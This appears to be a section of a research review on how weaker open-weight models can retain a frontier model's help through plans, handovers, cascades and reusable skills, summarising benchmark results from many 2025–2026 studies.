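### Executors that leave the plan

The executor may also stop following the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write plans and then carry them out in an ordinary agent loop, with the plan in the context. A program compared each plan with the actions that followed. It counted the plan's structure as intact if the model did every step the program could check in the planned order, regardless of how many extra actions it took in between.

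The paper reports that the share of intact trajectories was 22–45% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), Mind2Web (web tasks) and SWE-bench Verified, except that Gemma 4 kept to its plan in only 12% of the SWE-bench runs. On WebArena, the range was 42–68%. These figures are approximate. When two people judged a sample of the ALFWorld trajectories, their agreement with the program was about as low as their agreement with each other (a kappa of about 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

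On ALFWorld, the models followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and hardly any that were longer. Qwen3-Coder gained ten points on SWE-bench from Sonnet's plans, which had up to eight steps. If it behaved similarly there, it often did not follow them to the end. The plans could plausibly still have helped, because the most useful part of a repair plan may be the first line, which locates the fault.

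Leaving the plan is sometimes right, since the plan may be wrong. Oota and colleagues tested this by building scaffolds that themselves dispatch the steps. One holds the model to the original plan, and another lets the model revise the remaining steps after each result. The plans differed somewhat between the conditions, so the comparison is rough.

| Tasks and model | Plan in the context only | Scaffold enforces the original plan | Scaffold lets the model revise the rest |
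|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 54.0% | 55.0% | 66.2% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 26B | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-35B | 22.3% | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| SWE-bench, Gemma 4 26B | 12.6% | 24.7% | 17.0% |

Enforcing the plan raised scores in all six cases, by between about one point and 36. Drifting from the plan had therefore been lowering the models' scores, Gemma's most of all. (The paper's headline result, a rise from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, comes from a scaffold that tries several plans and keeps the best outcome, so it includes the benefit of extra attempts.) Each model wrote its own plans in these tests, so drifting from a frontier model's better plan could lower scores more. A user can reduce this loss without further help from the frontier model, because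 a scaffold that hands over one step at a time runs just as well with an open-weight model.

One result from the same study seems to contradict the SWE-bench experiment. A model graded the ALFWorld plans for quality, and the grades had almost no relation to success, with correlations no higher than 0.18. Yet Thangarajah and colleagues found that better planners produced more repairs, and they cite an analysis by Liu and colleagues of 16,991 programming trajectories in which plan quality was one of the main drivers of success. The ALFWorld plans mostly received high grades, so there was little difference in quality to correlate with success. The grader, Gemma 4, was also one of the small models in the study. It could tell whether a plan was sensible, but a frontier planner probably does better on SWE-bench because it is right about a particular program, which is much harder to judge by reading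 the plan.

Codeminer42's *Opus 4.7 vs GLM 5.1* gives an example of drift. The developer Edy Silva wanted a website plug-in to translate long articles in pieces. Claude Opus 4.7 planned and built one version. GLM 5.1, a cheaper open-weight model, built a second on its own and a third from Opus's plan. Opus had planned to send all the pieces for translation at the same time. In the third version, GLM divided the program into parts as planned but sent the pieces one after another, so an article in eight pieces might take sixteen minutes instead of two.

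Silva had to intervene about 18 times when GLM had the plan and about 8 times when it did not, and the version with the plan also took longer to build. Each version was run only once, and a slow hosting service caused many of the interventions. On an easier feature, Silva had earlier found that the same arrangement delivered nearly everything Opus did. The article concludes that the plan closes the gap in what to build but not in how to build it.

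### Events the plan did not foresee

Better planning can't always prevent a fixed plan from failing. In *Plan-and-Patch*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2026) mention planners that know too little about the environment, misjudge what an action requires, or rely on conditions that change during the work. In the programmer's case, the overlooked refund routine is an example of incomplete knowledge. If a colleague edited the rounding code the next day, conditions would have changed in a way no planner could have anticipated.

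Once access to the frontier model has ended, the weaker model has to do any replanning itself. The last two columns of the table above suggest that this can help or hurt. Letting the models revise their plans helped all three on household tasks, where surprises are usually simple, such as an empty drawer. On SWE-bench, it helped DeepSeek a little but lowered the other two models' scores by 6 and 8 points. A bad revision does more harm when the plan came from a frontier model, because the discarded steps were better than any the weaker model would have written.

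Zambrano and colleagues saw such revisions go wrong when a single agent updated its plan at every action. One agent, asked to reduce a product's price by 10%, entered the correct new price but, instead of saving it, kept reducing it until it ran out of actions. Another, asked for walking directions between two universities, marked the step "click Go" as done without clicking, then waited for results for the rest of the run. For two of the three models, following a fixed list of steps gave more repeatable successes than replanning, and for the third it made no difference.

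Replacing only the faulty part of a plan is less risky than rewriting all of it. In Kumar and colleagues' system, the planner includes the result the executor should see with each step, for example that a search returns one matching file. After a failure, the executor compares the history with the plan and marks the passage that needs to change. The planner then rewrites only that passage.

Small open models can repair some failed plans. On travel and scheduling problems they had not been specially trained on, an 8-billion-parameter planner that fills in gaps using the text on both sides repaired 53.7% of failed plans, while a conventional model of the same size, which writes from left to right, repaired 27.0%. Both received the same failed plans with the faulty passages already selected. Finding those passages is often difficult, because a mistake at one step may only show several steps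 later. The frontier model can make them easier to find by writing expected results into the plan before the user's access ends.

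## Shared work and repeated consultation

A weaker model that gets stuck halfway through a saved plan can't get help from the frontier model. During her two weeks of access, the programmer could have had the two models share the work. Researchers and companies have built many such arrangements, mostly to save money, since a small model on one's own hardware costs much less to run. A few of their experiments vary the amount of contact between the models on the same tasks, which gives some idea of what a user loses when access ends.

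A user can request the stronger model's contribution in advance and save it if it depends only on the task. But if the contribution depends on what the weaker model has done, such as where it got stuck, the user needs access to the stronger model at that moment.

### Help when the small model's answers disagree

*Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes COPE, a system that brings in the large model in stages. First, the small model writes eight one-sentence statements of the problem's goal and solves the problem once with each. If about three quarters of the answers agree, the system accepts the common answer. Otherwise, the large model writes a guideline of one or two sentences and the small model tries again. This time, the system accepts the common answer if about half agree. If fewer agree, the large model solves the problem itself.

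The most detailed test used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with EXAONE-3.5-2.4B as the small model and GPT-4o-mini as the large one.

| Arrangement | Correct | Large-model cost per million problems |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, one answer | 52.8% | – |
| Small model, most common of several answers | 65.2% | – |
| Small model with a large-model plan for every problem | 56.8% | $101 |
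| COPE without the third stage | 71.8% | $50 |
| Full COPE | 74.4% | $212 |
| Large model alone | 73.8% | $355 |

The small model answered 204 problems by itself and another 150 after reading a guideline. The large model answered the remaining 146, or 29%. The first two stages closed 77% of the gap between the small model's score of 65.2% and the large model's score. The full system closed 107% of it, but its lead over the large model could be due to chance.

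Most of the gain therefore came before the large model solved anything. The guidelines also depend only on the problem, so a user who knew the problems in advance could save a guideline for each and use it only when the small model's own answers disagreed with each other. That should come close to the same 71.8% with no further access to the large model.

The small model scored 8.4 points lower when it had a plan for every problem than when it voted over its own answers. Lee and colleagues do not explain the drop. The plans may have made the small model fail problems it could already solve, as they did for LLaDA on number puzzles, or answers based on the same plan may have shared its mistakes.

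The 77% probably overstates the guidelines' contribution, because the small model also got a second round of attempts and used goals it had written itself. Lee and colleagues did not test the first two stages without the large model's guidelines. When they removed all the plans from the full system, its score fell from 74.4% to 71.2%, so the plans do help.

### Help after a failed test

Programs give a clearer signal than disagreement because a model can run them. In *PaT*, Yoon, Lee and colleagues let a small model write and test up to five versions of a program. If all of them fail, a planner divides the problem into smaller functions and writes the top-level code that joins them. The small model then writes the functions, and the system returns to the planner if the result still fails. About a quarter of the problems needed more than the small model's first attempt.

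The planner was Qwen3-32B, and the small models came from the same family. Yoon and colleagues also had each small model plan for itself, a control that the COPE experiment lacks. The scores are averages over HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, and stricter versions of both.

| Small model | Plans for itself | Qwen3-32B plans | Qwen3-32B does everything | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
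| Qwen3-4B | 83.1% | 84.8% | 88.4% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 65% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.2% | 87.5% | 88.4% | 62% |

The gaps are only two to five points, so the percentages are unstable. But the smallest model recovered the smallest share, which fits the earlier finding that a good planner helps less when the executor struggles to carry out the steps.

A user could save the planner's first division of each problem, since it depends only on the problem. Later divisions also depend on which functions already work, so the user needs access to the planner while the job is running.

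An adviser that answers questions during a job requires even more contact. The system in *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) learns when a weaker agent should consult a stronger model. Across three benchmarks, it recovered 44–81% of the performance gap between the two for less than half of what the adviser would have cost working alone. Based on its analysis of failures, the paper lists the uptake of advice as something to improve, so the weaker agent evidently doesn't always use good advice. When access to the stronger model ends, the user loses the adviser but keeps the learned rule for when to consult it.

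Some systems replace the weaker model instead of advising it. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) monitors a 9-billion-parameter model on the ALFWorld household tasks and switches to a 27-billion-parameter model when the small one seems likely to fail. Switching was usually justified, because the small model, left alone, repeated an action three times in a row in 237 of 274 runs. The larger model took over in 254 of the tasks (93%), after a median of eight actions, which turned 113 failures into successes and two successes into failures. Hardly any of this improvement is transferred ability, because the larger model completed the work in most tasks.

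The larger model also solved more tasks when it took over earlier. Of 75 tasks that the small model had failed, it solved 56 when the switch came three actions before the recommended point, 52 when it came at that point and 47 when it came three actions after.

### A strong model in charge

In another group of systems, a strong model directs small models, which carry out the task. In DisCIPL, built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, GPT-4o writes a program that controls several copies of Llama-3.2-1B. One request was for a sentence of exactly 18 words with "Glasgow" as the fourth word, "in" as the eighth and "and" as the eleventh. The program encodes these rules, and the small models generate the words.

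According to MIT EECS's *Enabling small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks*, DisCIPL was about as accurate on such sentences as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, and cost 80% less. GPT-4o alone often put the keywords in the wrong places, and the small models alone came last on almost everything. So GPT-4o could write a program for a task that it couldn't do reliably itself. The program counts words exactly, which language models do badly, and a user could save it and reuse it for other sentences of the same form. This approach would help less with tasks whose rules are hard to write as code.

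*Delegent* (Lin, 2026) keeps the frontier model in charge of the whole job and has it pass tasks such as running tests or searching files to a small local model. With a 27-billion-parameter helper, this cut the frontier model's cost by 67% on long coding tasks and 59% on search tasks, with no loss in performance. A 2-billion-parameter helper cut the coding cost by almost as much, 66%. Most of the saving came from a short instruction that leaves the main coding to the frontier model. If a helper that small saves nearly as much, the ability must be almost entirely the frontier model's, and the programmer would keep very little of it after her two weeks.

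Cost savings in such systems don't measure transfer. *Minions* (2025) reports that cloud costs fell by a factor of 5 to 26 when a remote model delegated work to one on the user's device, but the device may still depend on the remote model for every task. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes teams of planner and worker agents that rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its documentation. Every configuration passed all the tests, so we can't tell from the results how much a better planner added.

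### Handing over half-finished work

The strong model can also start a job and leave the rest to the weaker one. The weaker model then receives the files as they stand and, if the user wants, a record of everything the strong model read and did.

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured how much each part contributes on SWE-bench Verified, the same 500 GitHub issues used in the planning experiment. They paired Claude Opus 4.7 with the weaker Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol with the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. They switched models at one of seven points, the latest of which was the median length of the strong model's runs on issues of similar difficulty. The scores are averages over the seven points and exclude jobs that ended before the switch.

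| What the weaker model received | Haiku 4.5 | Gap recovered | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.6% | 0% | 63.6% | 0% |
| The edited files only | 60.9% | 28% | 75.4% | 53% |
| Files and the strong model's summary | 66.8% | 56% | 79.8% | 72% |
| Files and the full record | 65.6% | 50% | 81.0% | 79% |
| Strong model does the whole job | 75.8% | 100% | 85.8% | 100% |

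Adding the record to the edits closes another 22 to 26 percentage points of the gap. A summary of the record does about as well and is more convenient to save. Sol had probably done most of the work behind Luna's 79%. A shared job cost $0.41 on average, compared with $0.47 for Sol alone and $0.05 for Luna alone.

When the weak model started and the strong one finished instead, the record hurt performance. Opus recovered 47% of the gap with Haiku's full record and 64% with only Haiku's edits, and for Sol the figures were 36% and 84%. The strong model seems to have followed the weaker one's wrong turns. Someone with limited access to a frontier model would therefore do better to use it at the beginning of a job.

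How far the strong model has to get before handing over depends on which two models are paired. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested handovers from three strong models to Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks. Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight model small enough to run on a workstation.

| Strong model | Alone | Handover at 30% of its run | Handover at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
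| GLM-5.3 | 61.1% | 61.1% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.5% | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1% | 56.6% | 67.3% |

One task is worth about 0.9 points here, so Kimi's gain at 75% is three tasks. How Qwen received the record also mattered. In the early handover from Kimi, Qwen scored 69.9% with the record in its context but only 56.6% when it had to look things up in a log file. With the record from Sol, which doesn't show its full reasoning, the log file worked slightly better.

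Li and colleagues looked at tasks that Qwen failed after one handover but completed after the next. One, from a different benchmark, was to fit the peaks in a Raman spectrum, which measures how a material scatters light. When Sol handed over at 30% of its run, it had looked at the data but had not worked out what the horizontal axis meant, and Qwen fitted the peaks on the wrong scale. By 45%, Sol had found and checked the conversion, x = 10⁷ / x_raw, and that piece of information was all Qwen needed to complete the task.

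Li and colleagues infer from such cases that a job is ready to hand over when a working draft exists, running or inspecting it has produced some feedback, and the remaining work is narrow. The feedback can be negative, as in another case where Qwen rebuilt a faulty file compressor after the stronger model had located the fault.

### Why a first edit may carry more than a plan

A workflow called prewalk switches from the strong model to a cheaper one at the strong model's first edit. Folkman (2026), in *My “Cheaper” AI Coding Handoff Cost 4× as Much*, reports that Stencil, which published the method, got 97% of GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate at 61% of its cost on SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software tasks. The 97% is a share of Sol's pass rate, not of the gap between the two models. If the cheaper model alone reached 80% of Sol's pass rate, the handover would have recovered 85% of the gap.

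Following a hidden instruction, the strong model first explores the code and plans. It writes a short to-do list with a check for each item, then makes its first edit. The scaffold then removes the planning instruction and switches to the cheaper model, which continues the same conversation. In *pi-prewalk* (lukeramsden, 2026), a version for the coding agent pi, the switch happens only after the strong model has both written the list and made an edit. Switching as soon as the list exists would leave the cheaper model to start the implementation itself.

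The programmer's rounding fault shows what the edit might add. With only a written plan, her weaker model has to reopen all the files and work out what each instruction means in the code. After a prewalk, its context already contains the text of the files and one finished change that it can imitate elsewhere. Making that change also tests the plan, because if the refund routine breaks, the frontier model can still revise the remaining steps.

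This only works if something checks the edit, because the trigger in pi-prewalk is the edit itself, which can be wrong. The record also contains dead ends that a good plan would leave out. The experiment by Ganz and colleagues supports passing on a record or summary with the edits, but it has no plan-only condition, so it doesn't show whether the first edit works better than a plan.

Folkman tried a reduced version, without the to-do list or the checks, on three small repair tasks. Sol worked until it made its first edit, and then Kimi K2.7 Code took over. Sol alone passed four of six runs for $2.74. The handover passed three of five (a sixth crashed) for $11.12. Folkman reasonably calls this a bad bargain. But Kimi alone passed none of its six runs, so this small result is encouraging for someone about to lose access to Sol.

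Hard steps can still occur after the switch to a cheaper model. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The handoff that saved 3%, not 30%*, replayed the logs of 20 agent jobs at a small company and marked where a handover would have happened. They classed 38% of the later steps as hard, and every job had at least one hard step well after the handover. Their definition of hard is broad, since it includes opening a new file, and they never ran the cheaper model to see whether it would fail. The result is still a reason to doubt that the difficult part ends with the first edit.

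### Contact needed and gap recovered

The table runs from the least contact with the strong model to the most.

| Arrangement | What the strong model does | Tasks | Gap recovered | Can the user save it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan | Writes up to eight steps | SWE-bench Verified | About a third (estimate) | Yes |
| COPE, first two stages | Writes a guideline for 59% of problems | MATH-500 | 77% | Yes, if the problems are known |
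| Handover of edits | Starts each job | SWE-bench Verified | 28% and 53% | For jobs already started |
| Handover of edits and record | Starts each job | SWE-bench Verified | 50% and 79% | For jobs already started |
| Planner after failed tests | Divides about a quarter of the problems | HumanEval and MBPP | 31–65% | The first division only |
| Adviser | Gives advice during the job | Three agent benchmarks | 44–81% | No |
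| Full COPE | Also solves 29% of the problems | MATH-500 | 107% | No |
| Frontier model in charge | Leads every job | Coding and search | No loss | No |

The share of the gap recovered doesn't rise steadily with more contact, partly because the rows differ in task and starting point. A maths problem can be solved in one answer, while a software repair takes dozens of steps in which a plan can go wrong. Yoon and colleagues start from a small model that plans for itself, and Ganz and colleagues from one with no help. For COPE, the starting point here is the small model's vote. With a single answer as the starting point, the same score would mean that the first two stages recovered 90% of the gap instead of 77%.

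Comparisons within one experiment are safer. In COPE, having the large model solve the leftover problems closed another 30 percentage points of the gap, but the programmer would lose that help when her access ended. In the handover experiment, the strong model's record added 22 to 26 points. She could keep the record, but it would help only with jobs the frontier model had already begun.

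## Skills and scaffolds reused after access ends

A skill may be the most useful thing the programmer can save because, unlike the record of a half-finished job, it helps with every later job of the same type, without retraining or further access to the frontier model.

Experiments on skills also come closer to her situation than most experiments on plans. The researchers finish the skill first, then test it on new tasks of the same type without the model that wrote it.

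### How a model writes and tests a skill

The quickest way to get a skill is to describe the job to the frontier model and save what it writes. A slower way is to improve the skill by trial and error. *SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) turns this slower method into a fixed procedure.

The weaker model attempts a batch of 40 practice tasks with a first version of the skill, and a program scores the attempts. A stronger model, GPT-5.5 in most of the experiments, reads the records in small groups, looks for recurring mistakes, and proposes passages to add, delete or replace. The system applies at most four of these edits. The weaker model then attempts a separate set of tasks with the edited skill, and the system keeps the edits only if the score goes up. It also shows the stronger model which edits failed so that it can try others. After four passes through the practice tasks, the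 skill is a text file of at most about 2,000 tokens, or three pages.

The programmer could use old invoices as practice tasks, because she knows their correct totals. Without known answers, the system couldn't tell a useful edit from one that only sounds sensible.

Comparing these skills with ones that GPT-5.5 wrote from a task description and never revised shows how much the practice adds. Yang and colleagues tested both kinds on six sets of tasks covering question answering, spreadsheets, two kinds of documents, mathematics and household errands. The table gives the average gain over working without a skill.

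| Weaker model | Unrevised skill | Revised skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 14 points | 27 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0 | 9 |

An unrevised skill can also make a model perform much worse. The one for OfficeQA, a set of questions about long US Treasury documents, cut GPT-5.4's score from 50.0% to 20.4%. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, found smaller effects on AFTER, their set of 382 workplace tasks. Skills drafted by a frontier model raised the average success rate by less than three percentage points across 13 models that had to answer in a single response without tools.

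Practice uses a lot of tokens, which could be a problem for someone with two weeks of access. *Branch2Skill* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced token use by learning more from each practice task. The weaker model tries up to three different next steps from the same point in a task and follows each to its outcome. The stronger model can then identify which decision caused a failure, rather than having to infer it from a single long record. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, Branch2Skill used 141 million tokens on the six sets of tasks, compared with 527 million for SkillOpt. The skills it produced for GPT-5.4-mini added 17.5 points on average, about two more than SkillOpt's.

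The weaker model also does most of this work. GPT-5.5 writes one revision for every two practice tasks, or 10 to 40 per set of tasks. A user could easily fit that into two weeks.

### Skills written as code

A skill can include programs that carry out part of the job. In *SKILL-DISCO*, Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o build a library of such programs from records of its own successes on the ALFWorld household tasks. GPT-4o rewrote each record as a short program and split it into parts, such as finding an object or heating it. It then grouped the parts that followed the same pattern, wrote one Python function for each group, and tested the functions on further tasks. This produced just five functions from 200 practice tasks. A typical pattern is to visit each place in turn, open whatever opens, and take the object once it turns up.

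The researchers then gave the library to other models without changing it. They did the same with a second library for WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites.

| Model | ALFWorld, no library | ALFWorld, with library | WebArena, no library | WebArena, with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2% | 91.0% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5% | 98.5% | 21.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 94.8% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
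| GPT-4o, the author | 96.3% | 99.3% | 23.9% | 29.1% |

The 9-billion-parameter model's score on ALFWorld rose by 44 percentage points, which the paper gives as 80.8% because it measures the gain relative to the starting score. The paper also says the small model outperformed GPT-4o, which wrote the library. It did so by three tasks out of 134, and only when GPT-4o worked without the library. With the library, GPT-4o completed one more task than the small model. Even so, the small model closed 98% of the gap between its starting score and that of GPT-4o with the library, which is more than almost any plan or handover achieved.

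ALFWorld is unusually well suited to this because it has few possible actions and their results are predictable, so a function can do the searching by itself. One call replaced 5.6 actions on average and up to 33, and no call failed. The small model mostly had to choose the right function. On WebArena, where pages vary much more, 21.5% of the calls failed and the gains were between zero and nine points. The relative figures make this difference hard to see, since the 4-billion-parameter model's 8.6-point gain on WebArena appears in the paper as 85.3%.

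A library like this is close to a scaffold that the strong model wrote, like GPT-4o's program for building sentences in DisCIPL. Without the library, the 9-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller one from the same family, so some of the 44 points may come from fixing a simple problem that a much weaker author could also have fixed. Guo and colleagues did not have the small models build their own libraries, so the experiment can't settle this.

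### Steps that a strong model leaves out

A skill that helps a strong model can make a weaker model perform worse. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from public skills that improved strong models' results, including Anthropic's for spreadsheets. In six of eight set-ups, weaker models did worse with these skills than with none.

Lan and colleagues think this happens because the strong model adds steps that the skill doesn't mention. After editing a spreadsheet, for example, it reopens the file and checks the cells it changed. A weak model does only the steps written in the skill.

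The system looks for the missing steps by comparing a strong model's runs with a weak model's. Both models do the same 20 practice tasks with the same skill, and another model turns each record into a list of steps, labelled by purpose (such as preparing, acting or checking). A program then lines up the two lists in the way that gives the lowest mismatch score. A step with no partner adds 1 to the score, and a pair of steps adds between 0 and 1, depending on how far their labels differ. Dividing the score by the combined number of steps in the two lists gives a distance between 0 and 1. For example, if two runs of five steps each have a mismatch score of 4, their distance is 4/10, or 0.4.

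The distance measures only how much the runs differ, so a model examines the differences and edits the skill's text to repair it. It makes missing steps compulsory, with a way to tell when each is complete, and prohibits harmful extra steps. The weak model then tries again with the new text, for up to six rounds, and the system keeps the version that does best on 30 other tasks.

In the table, the gap is between the weak model without a skill and the strong model with the public skill. The strong model is GPT-5.4 for the GPT models and Qwen3.5-122B for the Qwen models.

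| Weak model and tasks | No skill | Public skill | Rewritten skill | Strong model, public skill | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, spreadsheets | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% | 67.5% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, spreadsheets | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% | 67.5% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, spreadsheets | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% | 59.5% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Treasury documents | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% | 57.1% | 4% |
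| GPT-5.4-mini, Treasury documents | 21.4% | 14.3% | 30.0% | 57.1% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, data analysis | 74.7% | 68.7% | 80.7% | 86.0% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, data analysis | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, data analysis | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% | 74.0% | 5% |

Rewriting the skill undid the damage in every case. But much of the improvement over the public skill just returned the weak model to its score without a skill, and in half of the set-ups it ended up no more than four points above that score. Lan and colleagues accept that spelling out steps helps a model that skips them but does little for a model that can't perform them. The two small Qwen models probably can't perform them.

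The rewritten spreadsheet skill also helped with a different task, answering questions about tables. GPT-4.1-mini got 69.2% right with the rewritten skill and 44.4% with the public one, but without a no-skill score we can't tell how much of that difference again comes from undoing harm caused by the public skill. GPT-5.4's own spreadsheet score rose from 67.5% to between 76.5% and 81.3% with skills rewritten for weaker models, so evidently it also sometimes fails to check its work.

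The programmer would therefore do well to try her open-weight model on a few old invoices before the two weeks are over. The frontier model can then use the weaker model's failures to write skills that suit it.

### What the weaker model could have written itself

We can't count any of these gains as uplift until we know what the weaker model could have achieved with a skill it wrote itself. Three studies allow that comparison. In SkillOpt, Yang and colleagues used the weaker model as the editor instead of GPT-5.5 and kept everything else the same.

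*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) had each model build skills from its own attempts while keeping growing notes on what had failed and why, then swapped the finished skills between models. *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (PASE) (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) similarly swapped spreadsheet skills that pair a text with a program.

The gap here runs from the weaker model with its own skill to the stronger model with its own skill, so it excludes everything the weaker model could have done unaided. The WikiSkill and PASE rows are averages over several sets of tasks.

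| Study, weaker model and tasks | No skill | Own skill | Stronger model's skill | Stronger model, own skill | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt, GPT-5.4-mini, spreadsheets | 36.1% | 43.2% | 47.5% | 80.7% | 11% |
| SkillOpt, GPT-5.4-nano, spreadsheets | 23.5% | 35.4% | 42.5% | 80.7% | 16% |
| SkillOpt, GPT-5.4-mini, web questions | 75.9% | 78.3% | 80.2% | 87.3% | 21% |
| SkillOpt, GPT-5.4-nano, web questions | 55.8% | 69.9% | 74.8% | 87.3% | 28% |
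| WikiSkill, Qwen-3.5-4B | 26.2% | 38.5% | 42.8% | 63.3% | 17% |
| WikiSkill, Qwen-3.5-9B | 29.9% | 47.4% | 52.0% | 63.3% | 29% |
| PASE, Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 62.8% | 64.1% | 66.3% | 36% |
| PASE, Gemma 4 31B | 48.9% | 59.1% | 60.6% | 66.3% | 21% |

In SkillOpt, the weaker model's own skill provided 56–74% of the benefit of the skill from the stronger model, GPT-5.5. The share was 74% and 79% in WikiSkill, where the stronger model was Qwen-3.6-27B, and 87% and 96% in PASE, where it was Qwen3.7-Plus. Most of the benefit therefore did not require the stronger model, whose skill added between one and seven points.

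It helps to look at what the skills contain.

SkillOpt's spreadsheet skill includes a rule to write calculated values, not formulas, into cells, because the program that marks the tasks reads only values. GPT-5.5 also lacked this information, and its score rose from 41.8% to 80.7% with a skill. GPT-5.4-mini scored 43.2% with its own skill, slightly more than GPT-5.5 without one. Rules like this describe the task, and any model that practises it and receives its scores has a fair chance of discovering them. A company's accounting software surely has similar quirks, so old invoices with known totals may be more useful to a programmer building a skill for it than a frontier model to write the skill.

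In all of these experiments, though, the weaker model could already do some of the tasks, so it could learn from its own attempts. A model that fails every practice task learns only what doesn't work, and SKILL-DISCO, which builds its library from successes, would have nothing to start with. A frontier model's skill could matter far more on such tasks, which are also the ones that should worry a developer most. None of the three studies reports results for them separately.

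### Whether a stronger author writes better skills

PASE suggests that stronger models write more useful skills. Skills written by Qwen3.7-Plus, the strongest of the three models, gave every model that used them its best average score. But the two weaker models scored only 1.3 and 1.5 points higher with those skills than with their own. All the tasks involved spreadsheets or tables.

WikiSkill has more varied tasks and a wider range of authors, and its results are much less consistent. The table shows two of its five task sets, with the authors ordered by strength from left to right.

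| Model using the skill | Tasks | No skill | Skill by Qwen-3.5-4B | Skill by Qwen-3.6-27B | Skill by Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Mathematics | 29.1% | 49.7% | 59.7% | 62.6% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Mathematics | 28.2% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mathematics | 33.9% | 73.1% | 73.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Spreadsheets | 14.6% | 21.1% | 33.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Spreadsheets | 24.3% | 25.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |
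| Gemma-4-31B | Spreadsheets | 48.3% | 37.1% | 72.0% | 68.8% |

In mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote a better skill for Gemma than Gemini did, and a much better one than Gemma wrote for itself (56.7%). The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about research-level theorems, and short advice can raise scores on it considerably. In SkillOpt, a single accepted edit to the skill raised GPT-5.5's score on the same benchmark from 37.6% to 66.9%. One rule in that skill is to prefer the strongest statement the evidence supports over weaker statements that are also true. A small model can find such a rule by trial and error, and a larger model can then apply it better than the small model could.

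Spreadsheet skills are longer and have to describe working procedures, so the author's competence matters more. The smallest model's skill was nearly useless to the 9-billion-parameter model and harmful to Gemma. But a stronger author added nothing beyond a certain level, as Gemini's skills were slightly worse than those of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. This result conflicts with PASE less than it seems to, because even the weakest author in PASE had 27 billion parameters, and the authors' skills differed by only a few points.

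Belikova and colleagues also report that weaker models gave better results, but they varied which model's practice records went into the skill. Records from weaker models produced skills that worked better across models than records from stronger ones, and a mixture of records from several models did best, with 73.1% against 36.0–59.4% for any single source. They suggest that imperfect attempts are more instructive, which makes sense because if a model never makes a mistake, its records don't show which mistakes to warn others about. In an extreme example from WikiSkill, Gemini solved every ALFWorld validation task before it had a skill, so the system stopped at once and Gemini never wrote one.

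In a smaller experiment, Belikova and colleagues varied which model wrote the skills. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model, used presentation and spreadsheet skills that either it or a stronger model had revised. With five practice tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's version of the presentation skill passed 87.5% of the checks and GPT-oss-120B's own version passed 79.3%. For spreadsheets, both models' versions passed 68%, and GPT-5.5's passed 56.1%. Each skill was tested on only three tasks, so these differences could easily be due to chance. But every model's version did better with five practice tasks than with one, often by more than ten points, so varied practice may matter more than which model writes the skill.

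It therefore seems best for the programmer to have the frontier model write instructions for handling the mistakes her weaker model makes. SkillOpt, Branch2Skill and Skill Transfer all work this way.

### Where reused skills fail

A skill can fit its original work too closely. Belikova and colleagues developed two versions of a skill for handling PDF files, one for project managers, who need summaries for executives, and one for data scientists, who need to extract figures. In its own role, the project managers' version raised performance by 11.7 points and the data scientists' version by 6.2. When they swapped the versions, both lowered performance, by 4.8 to 7.5 points. The skill's name and the file type were the same in both roles, so a user would have had little warning.

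A skill can also be fitted to a particular model. The spreadsheet skill by Qwen-3.5-4B included instructions to write Python commands on a single line and to convert values to text in certain ways, which kept the small model from making errors when it ran code. When Gemini followed these instructions, its score fell from 50.5% to 18.1%, because it could no longer write one complete script and used up its allowance of steps on small checks. This failure mostly affects people who move to a stronger model. Those who move to a weaker one are more likely to run into the missing steps that Lan and colleagues found.

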